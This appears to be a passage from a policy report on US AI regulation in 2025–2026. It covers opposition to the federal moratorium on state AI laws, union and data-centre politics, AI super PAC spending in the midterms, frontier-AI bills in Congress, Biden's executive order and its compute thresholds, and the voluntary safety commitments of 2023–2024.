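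The opposition soon spread far beyond the unions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the critics. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) adds the Teamsters, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. State officials had their own AI laws to protect, and in California alone the ban threatened 20 existing laws and 30 proposals before the legislature.

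The unions' case had little to do with frontier risk. In a letter to senators on 18 June, the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other labour bodies described what AI was doing to their members: secret algorithms were setting nurses' schedules, generative AI was copying performers' likenesses, and employers were monitoring warehouse workers in the bathroom. They did not mention extinction, biological weapons or loss of control. They came closest to frontier risk when they warned that nobody can easily predict what AI will be able to do next year, let alone in ten years. Safety researchers use a similar argument, but the unions used it to defend state powers in general.

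Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican senator whose change of mind mattered most, also had other concerns. She had negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz. The AFL-CIO (2025) told senators on 30 June that it was "dangerously worse than the original version". Blackburn then abandoned it, saying it could let large technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. Tennessee already had a law, the ELVIS Act, against unauthorised AI copies of performers.

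Safety groups opposed the moratorium too. After the vote, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours AI regulation, told Congress that freezing state laws without a serious replacement was a "political nonstarter", the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* reported. States had hardly any frontier AI laws yet, so safety groups were mainly protecting the chance to pass them. The governors of California and New York had not yet signed SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the two best-known state laws on frontier models.

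The 99 to 1 vote greatly overstates opposition to the moratorium. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst who had supported the moratorium, explained that Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their senators after Blackburn's withdrawal. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, which quotes him, accepts this explanation and calls the result a very close win. The political scientist Baobao Zhang, quoted in the Maxwell School's *Zhang Weighs in on the AI Moratorium Defeat*, suggested that the administration may have given up the moratorium to pass the rest of the bill by Independence Day. The safety groups, a minor part of the coalition, could have made the difference only if the real margin was small.

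### Two more attempts to override the states

In November 2025, Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The AFL-CIO's president, Shuler (2025), urged Congress to refuse and to follow the federation's principles on privacy, transparency, training and workers' rights when regulating AI. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed this defeat and the earlier one to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws.

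The third attempt included one. On 4 June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) explains that the draft would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, but let them keep their laws on how people use them, including protections for workers, children and privacy.

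Unions and child-safety groups rejected the draft Great American AI Act even though, on paper, it left in place most of the state powers they cared about while moving frontier safety rules to the federal level. The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions answered "Hard no" in the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. About 140 signatories, mostly organisations, then sent congressional leaders Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signatories included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, the Writers Guild of America West, and Food & Water Watch.

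Their main objection was that nobody could separate development from use. Companies prevent dangerous model behaviour largely through training, so they could argue that almost any rule about a model's behaviour is a rule about development. The letter's examples are instructions for a biological weapon, child sexual abuse material and racial discrimination in lending. The signatories were therefore defending their own laws at least as much as anyone's frontier rules.

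They called the frontier proposals on audits and enforcement "legitimate", but complained that the draft would not force any company to make a product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group similarly criticised the draft for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

Only one of the 140 signatories, The Alliance for Secure AI, is clearly a group concerned mainly with advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which published the two open letters of 2023, did not sign, and neither did PauseAI, a protest group founded that year. They may have had other reasons for not signing, such as liking the audits or not having been asked. Still, not everyone who opposed the bill should be counted as a supporter of frontier safety.

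### Unions divided over data centres

The AFL-CIO made AI a larger part of its politics during 2026. In April its president, Liz Shuler, said that unions would make limits on AI a key issue in the midterm elections (Ryan, 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). Two months later AI dominated much of the discussion at the federation's convention, where Shuler complained to Axios of a "dearth of leadership" among elected officials (Axios, 2026, *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*). By late October the federation was writing its own AI bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). Whether that bill requires safety tests for frontier models will be good evidence of how much unions care about such tests.

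So far, the AFL-CIO has mostly lobbied states for things other than frontier AI rules. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes its campaign against workplace surveillance and against health care decisions made by AI without human oversight. The Teamsters want a human safety operator in every driverless taxi and truck. These demands would constrain employers and vehicle companies, but they would not limit which models developers could train.

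Other unions now have reasons to want AI companies to grow. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that data centres accounted for all the growth in American nonresidential construction spending in July 2026. The coalition of building trades unions had announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. *Exclusive: AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that AI companies and unions formed a new group in September to promote data centres. Bomey names OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, and the electricians' and plumbers' unions as partners in opposing construction bans.

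The electricians', ironworkers', boilermakers' and painters' unions signed the AFL-CIO's letter against the moratorium in June 2025, but none of them signed the June 2026 letter. Different organisations ran the two letters, so the unions' absence from the second does not prove that they changed sides, though it is consistent with what happened to their members' work in between.

The teachers' union rejected the Great American AI Act, but it also trains teachers in a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill for a national halt to data centre construction, but later said that the union did not support such a halt. The president of an office workers' union argued publicly that all unions should oppose data centres because of the technology those centres make possible. Mills Rodrigo concludes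 that the labour movement cannot use popular anger at AI until it settles this disagreement or overrules some of its most powerful members.

### Rival super PACs in the midterms

Organised groups can also seek influence by spending on elections. In the United States, much of this money comes from super PACs, political action committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic.

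Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries.

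His defeat might frighten other legislators who are considering frontier rules. But Micah Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of safeguards. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that candidates who favoured AI safety rules were "far from silenced" after that day's primaries.

Leading the Future then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews was attacking data centres, so the nickname is weak evidence of whether voters were worried about the models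 inside them.

The AI industry's defeat in the 2026 midterms was smaller than some accounts suggest. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. But White's later review, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes about $170 million of the money to cryptocurrency groups. Most Republicans supported by Public First also lost, in an election that gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. A bad year for Republicans explains these results better than a revolt against weak AI rules does. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says anger over data centres helped Democrats, but *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

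### The local votes against data centres

Voters' preferences were much clearer when they could vote on data centres directly. On 3 November they favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including 17 full or partial bans, and defeated 13 measures in favour of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. The side favouring limits had also won all six earlier local votes that year.

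The 41 places are not a fair sample of the country, since towns tend to vote on data centres where somebody wants to build one or where opponents have organised. More than half of the 40 results against data centres came from Ohio, and nine of the 40 measures were non-binding. Even so, people in these places voted rather than just telling a pollster that they disliked AI, and many of them changed local law.

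Voters who opposed data centres had reasons that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions electricity costs, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution and describes a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. A developer could satisfy some of these voters without changing its models. For example, a new measure in Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives.

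### Would this coalition defend frontier safety?

There is a good case that AI regulation now has a constituency it lacked in 2023. Its members have helped to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, and politicians have noticed. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that in September 2026 some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Nineteen months earlier, Leicht had heard almost nothing from the party about Vance's speech. The constituency can also protect frontier rules without caring about them, because a general ban on state AI regulation would remove California's frontier law along with the state's AI protections for workers and children.

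That accidental protection depends on opponents attacking all the state laws together. As Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said after the moratorium's defeat, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." Suppose Congress overrode only the laws on frontier models and, in exchange, limited workplace surveillance and children's use of chatbots. A union that got what it wanted would have little reason to hold out for tests of models' biological weapons risks. The Great American AI Act came closest to such an offer, but it gave unions little that was new, and its vagueness about which state laws it would override threatened the ones they already had. So their refusal doesn't show that they would refuse a better deal.

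Leicht warned safety advocates in February 2025 against allying with workers who feared for their jobs or environmentalists who opposed data centres. He expected such alliances to bring quick wins but to make the safety movement responsible for its partners' least popular demands. The moratorium fight counts against part of this advice, since safety groups gained a great deal from the moratorium's defeat and probably could not have achieved it alone. His warning applies better to data centres, where siding with local opponents would mean fighting some of the unions that helped to defeat the moratorium.

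The available evidence suggests that AI regulation has a broad constituency, but that frontier safety has a much narrower one. Unions have millions of members and can punish politicians, but they have mostly fought over work, children and state powers. Public First has money and cares about frontier rules, but it relies heavily on one AI company and lost its most expensive race. The claim that frontier safety had no organised constituency was therefore nearly true in early 2025, but is too strong for late 2026.

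### What did the 2023 networks contribute?

The people who brought frontier risk to governments in 2023 did little to assemble this coalition. Many of its members already had their own complaints. Demand Progress cites a 2023 appeal by 54 attorneys general for Congress to study how AI harms children, which was unrelated to the Bletchley Park summit. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* quotes Jason Hausenloy as saying that the proposed moratorium "awakened a new, populist coalition". If he is right, the politicians who wanted less regulation did more to unite supporters of regulation than safety advocates had.

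The clearest direct link came late, in spring 2026, when the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups led a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute signed only after the organisers had submitted the letter.

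The election money is more closely connected to 2023. Dario Amodei, one of the three executives who met Sunak in Downing Street, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that it not spend the money on elections. It's hard to see who would have paid for a $15 million defence of Bores other than people who had worried about frontier risk for years.

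Frontier developers also supplied some of the coalition's arguments. To explain why training matters, Demand Progress cites the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to publish after the surge started, and quotes no safety campaigners. In these frameworks, each company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The signatories used them to argue that the companies do their most important safety work during training.

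The extinction warnings of 2023 may have reached a wider public as one more reason to resent the AI industry, which the people who issued them did not intend. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and AI systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

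## What did Washington turn into law?

When unions and governors fought for state AI laws in 2025, almost no federal law could have replaced them. The 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) consulted well over a hundred experts on AI but passed no law on frontier risk. Biden's executive order served partly as a substitute for a law until Trump cancelled it. Members of Congress have since proposed much tougher bills, but none had become law by early December 2026.

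### From the Insight Forums to a roadmap

*US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) counts more than 150 experts from industry, universities and civil society at Schumer's nine Insight Forums. Only two of them, including the former Google executive Eric Schmidt, were invited to more than one forum. The senators therefore heard from a much wider group than the half-dozen people around Sunak, although they chose the guests themselves and kept the discussions off the record.

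Senate committees can amend a bill and send it to the floor, but a forum cannot. AI falls under many of these committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Schumer's group wanted to complement the committees' work. Anything the group learned would therefore have to go back to the committees before it could become law.

On 15 May 2024, Schumer and the three senators who ran the forums with him published a 31-page roadmap. It contained no new bill but endorsed a few already introduced, such as the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to shared computing power and data. It mostly encouraged committees to "consider" or "develop" legislation on subjects from privacy to deepfakes. Schumer had said earlier that month that the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan". The roadmap's most concrete goal was $32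 billion a year in funding for AI work outside defence.

The roadmap called for Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute and write legislation supporting research on AI risks. It left artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, for further study. Committees were to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then devise a policy. Schumer had asked his forum guests much the same questions five months earlier.

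Two other subjects for study could have led to strong controls. The senators wanted a way to decide when to restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons information. But the roadmap came out less than eight months before the end of the Congress, with an election in between. Then, as Axios reported that December, the Senate Commerce Committee several times had to reschedule a markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on bills.

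The House finished even later, in December 2024, when its bipartisan task force published its report a few weeks before the Congress ended. House leaders had announced the 24-member group that February. The Congressional Research Service counts 66 findings and 89 recommendations in the report. The task force advised Congress to check whether a problem was new to AI before legislating, and to leave regulation to the agencies that already oversee each sector. That advice works less well for frontier models, which belong to no single sector, than for products like diagnostic tools, which a medical regulator can assess.

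### How many AI laws did Congress pass?

Two widely used counts seem to conflict. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, counted more than 150 AI-related bills in 2023 and 2024, none of which became law, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School of public affairs. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills mentioning AI since the 115th Congress.

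The Congressional Research Service's count covers more than eight years, from the start of the 115th Congress in January 2017 to May 2025, while the Brennan Center's covers only two years.

The counts can also differ because AI provisions often pass inside larger laws. If a committee copies a senator's AI bill into the annual defence act and the original bill never gets a vote, someone counting bills will record a failure even though its text became law. Nearly half of the laws in the longer count are AI provisions in spending or defence acts. So "none enacted" can be true of AI bills even if Congress passed some AI provisions in 2023 and 2024.

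Neither count includes a general law regulating AI. The Congressional Research Service found that none of the enacted laws gave an agency broad power over the development or use of AI, or prohibited any use of it. The Service considers the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 arguably the most expansive. That act created an office to support federal AI work, a committee to coordinate agencies and another to advise them. Congress passed it as part of a defence act almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was not a result of the 2023 surge.

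### The bills on frontier risk

Most AI bills in the 118th Congress were not about frontier AI safety. Seven months into that Congress, the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Federal legislative proposals pertaining to generative AI* (2023) observed that people had begun to divide AI risks into "near-term" and "existential" ones. Bills in the previous Congress had mostly dealt with the near-term ones, such as discrimination, privacy and harmful content. Two later proposals came closest to the concerns of the Bletchley Park summit.

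The Future of AI Innovation Act would have established the US AI Safety Institute in law. The Commerce Department had set up the institute inside its standards agency, NIST, without a vote in Congress, so a later secretary could close it without one. Under the act, only Congress could have abolished it. The act also provided for standards, testing tools and research, but it would not have let the institute license models or forbid their release.

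Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Republican Todd Young introduced the bill on 18 April 2024. Their co-sponsors included Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the moratorium on state laws a year later. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* records that technology companies and advocacy groups also supported the institute. The committee approved the bill on 31 July, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), but Cantwell did not report it to the full Senate until 18 December. It was placed on the Senate's calendar that day, as The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows, and never reached a vote.

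By then its sponsors had tried to attach it to legislation that Congress had to pass before the end of the year. Axios reported that a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, blocked the attempt. Cruz saw the bill as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. In committee, he had proposed replacing its entire text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and anything similar, but no other senator supported him. His objection mattered much more after Republicans won the Senate in November, because he was about to become the committee's chair and any deal in December would bind it.

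Schumer said he and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election. He had an obvious interest in blaming them, though Cruz's objections make his account plausible. Young said nobody had offered a substantive objection to the bill, and that he was happy to "call it something else".

Negotiators had little left to settle in the text itself. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), which compares the Senate bill with the House version, notes that the Senate bill required "the Director" to establish the institute without specifying which director. In another part of the bill, the word meant the head of the National Science Foundation. Negotiators could have fixed such a mistake quickly.

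This was the sort of cheap, bipartisan measure that Leicht thought Congress could still pass quietly. Its failure is good evidence that frontier safety had no organised constituency at the time. Industry and nearly the whole committee supported the bill, yet a few senators could stop it, and no group with votes or money seems to have made them regret it. Young and Cantwell reintroduced it on 26 February 2026, this time to authorise the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026).

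The second proposal was much tougher. In April 2024 the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King sent Schumer's group a plan for federal oversight of frontier AI. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Sen. Angus King, 2024) called it the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks. The plan covered the development and deployment of frontier models and the hardware used for them.

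The four senators and the Democrat Maggie Hassan turned the plan into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, concerned only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, according to the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Developers would have had to meet standards for security and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, according to *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. The bill would also have prohibited companies from deploying risky models.

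The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before the Congress ended and Romney retired. AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy, lists no action after the introduction in its record, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024). With so little time left, the bill could serve only as a draft for others to use.

### Why could one signature end Biden's order?

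Biden signed his order while the Insight Forums were still meeting. An executive order cannot create a new power to regulate companies, so Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to demand information from them. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War to help presidents direct industry for national defence. It was open to dispute whether a president could use it to require regular reports on commercial AI, and no court settled the question before the order ended.

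The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop powerful models with possible military uses. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and their safety test results. Until the department defined these models more precisely, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

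A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and spending 40% of its capacity on useful work, would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. It would take about 290 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training GPT-4 probably took about a fifth as many operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models rather than existing ones.

Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. The government could therefore learn who was able to train a very large model before training began.

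A compute threshold is useful because a company can estimate how much compute it will use before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match the capabilities of an older one above it. The order also required only reports, so a company could tell the government that its model had failed a safety test and then release it anyway.

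Trump ended the reporting duty on 20 January 2025 by revoking the order. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but it did not require a president to ask AI companies for reports. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting regulation in September 2024 but not finished it. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because to repeal one, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and defend its reasons in court.

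Rules for the government's own use of AI fared better than the reporting duty, which Congress had not required and President Trump abolished. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress had required the White House budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The Trump administration rewrote that guidance in April 2025, telling agencies to use AI more quickly but also to manage its risks and prioritise "safe, secure, and resilient" systems, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The legal requirement may not fully explain why the guidance survived, since companies also object less to guidance for civil servants than to a reporting duty.

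It was reasonable for Biden to issue an executive order rather than wait for a statute, because waiting would probably have left him with nothing. He issued the order seven months after GPT-4's release, and in the following fourteen months Congress did not even authorise a testing institute. But the order may have made a statute harder to pass, since Cruz opposed the bill to authorise the institute largely because he associated it with Biden.

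### Tougher bills in 2025 and 2026

Frontier risk returned to Congress in stronger forms. The table compares the two main proposals of 2024 with the most important later ones.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 | Cantwell, Young | Give the testing institute a basis in law | Senate calendar; new version introduced in 2026 |
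| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan | Require security and testing, prohibit deployment of risky models | Introduced |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | Set up a testing programme in the Energy Department | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | Require safety frameworks and audits, override state laws on development for three years | Discussion draft |
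| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Obernolte, Franklin, Trahan | Require audits, incident reports and risk assessments under national standards | Introduced |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Let the government block unsafe models, override state laws | No published text |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Require safety frameworks, let the government stop dangerous models in an emergency | Outline |

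Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licences for advanced AI in September 2023. Their later bill would make the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. In September 2026 Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "firm it up" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). That month the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that swarms of rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

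The 269-page Great American AI Act defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call. Its main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have to publish how they assess such risks, protect model weights and respond to serious incidents. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. A company with billions in revenue could afford that for a while, but the 2023 commitments carried no penalty for companies that broke them.

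On 23 July Jay Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. The sponsors said its requirements would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Separating out the frontier rules made the proposal easier to understand but did not end the dispute over state laws.

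The Senate negotiators went further than Obernolte. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who would run the tests.

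One of these negotiators was Cruz, who less than two years earlier had helped stop Congress from writing a purely advisory institute into law. Some of his reasons for opposing the institute no longer applied, because Biden was out of office and the new draft would override state laws, as Cruz had long wanted. But he was also writing publicly about biological and nuclear risks, so frontier safety had become more acceptable among Senate Republicans.

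Acceptance did not produce an agreement, and by 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any markup would have to wait until after the election. In the House, Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the danger a "hoax". News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a weak one on electricity costs.

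More plans followed anyway. In October, Cantwell published a framework that gave the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). On 19 November, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released their outline of the SAFE AI Act. Unlike the Obernolte and Senate drafts, the act would let states adopt stronger protections. It would also add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger. The three were still seeking advice on the text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

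All of these bills will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that Trump can veto whatever they pass, and expects that threat to produce lighter rules. Congress could also end up enacting no rules, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach the president and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

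The revival took some of its text from the drafts of 2023 and 2024, but most of its urgency came from later events. Aides told Roll Call that the Senate negotiators were building on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Young and Cantwell reused their own bill, and the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act resembles the Romney group's prohibition on risky models, whether or not its sponsors intended the resemblance. Kingdon would have expected specialists to keep such proposals ready for the next policy window. But Hawley and Blumenthal based their case on incidents in 2026, and Solender traces much of September's activity to warnings by current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI.

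### Does Congress ever legislate on technology?

Congress passes few major laws on any subject, so its failure to pass one on frontier AI may be weak evidence of how much support AI safety has. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that Congress has "stalled" on technology for two decades while states did the work. Schumer's roadmap also endorsed a comprehensive privacy law, and Congress didn't pass that either.

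A rough calculation supports this reply. Only about 1% to 2% of bills in recent Congresses have become law in their own right. At 2%, we would expect three laws from 150 bills, and the chance of getting none would be about 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰). At 1%, that chance rises to 22%. These figures assume the bills were independent, but many AI bills overlapped and faced the same opponents, which made a complete failure even more likely. The Brennan Center's count of zero is therefore weak evidence that AI bills did worse than others.

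Congress can still pass technology laws when enough members want to. In April 2024, during the same Congress, it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, about seven weeks after the bill was introduced. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. PYMNTS compares the act to similar state bills. The first law targeted a foreign adversary, and the second addressed a harm with identifiable victims. Catastrophic AI risk had neither in 2024, though some senators tried to cast China as the adversary by stressing competition with it. Solender adds that Congress has cooperated most readily during or after crises, as when it passed infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws in 2021 and 2022.

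The reply is also more convincing for some bills than for others. Congress would probably have rejected a licensing system for frontier models under almost any circumstances. But authorising a small institute was the kind of thing it had done for AI in 2020, through a defence act and without much public attention. Congress's failure to authorise the institute is harder to attribute to general gridlock, and suggests that the surge left frontier safety with less support in Congress than its sponsors had assumed.

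The calculation is about what Congress's low output implies about support. How easily the next government could undo the results is a separate question. When Trump took office, there was no federal law on frontier AI for him to repeal. A statute would not have guaranteed much, since Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law in 2025, but an unenforced statute would still have been available for a later president to enforce.

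## How much did the voluntary commitments and summit declarations bind anyone?

Without a statute, governments that wanted something from AI companies in 2023 mostly had to ask for promises. Four texts contain the main ones.

| Text | Who accepted it | Main promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 9 more | Test new models, protect model weights, publish reports | None |
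| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | G7 governments; no list of companies | 11 actions for developers, from testing to watermarking | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, later New Zealand | Study frontier risks together and build national policies | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 4 more | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks exceed its limits | Paris summit, February 2025 |

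None of the four provides for penalties, inspections or enforcement in court. A company that breaks its commitments may lose some reputation. A regulator might also treat a knowingly false promise to customers as deception, but it would then be enforcing consumer law rather than the commitment.

### What the signatories promised

Some of the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) required very little of the companies. They agreed to support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, work that several of them already advertised. They also agreed to guard unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, which was already in their commercial interest. The promise to test models for biological, cyber and self-replication risks was more demanding, but it covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so GPT-4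 was exempt.

The White House announced a second group of signatories in September 2023 (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). It also changed the benchmark to each company's own best model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Under the original wording, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without having to test them. Apple joined in July 2024. All the companies intended their promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, so Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not cancel them.

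The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, wrote its code for developers everywhere. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, offers "voluntary guidance" and mostly lists what organisations "should" do. A company that never endorsed the code cannot really breach it. The code covers the same weapons and cyber risks as the White House promises, along with disinformation, privacy and copyright. The governments added that developers should not build systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety or human rights, but did not define "substantial". They also promised to propose monitoring tools, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a scheme in which companies report on their own practices.

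A government could sign the Bletchley Park declaration and do nothing at home without breaching it. The signatories made promises mainly to each other. In the text published by the UK government, they resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and "risk-based policies" at home, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They only encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024, which they did. They also supported research that led to the international scientific report.

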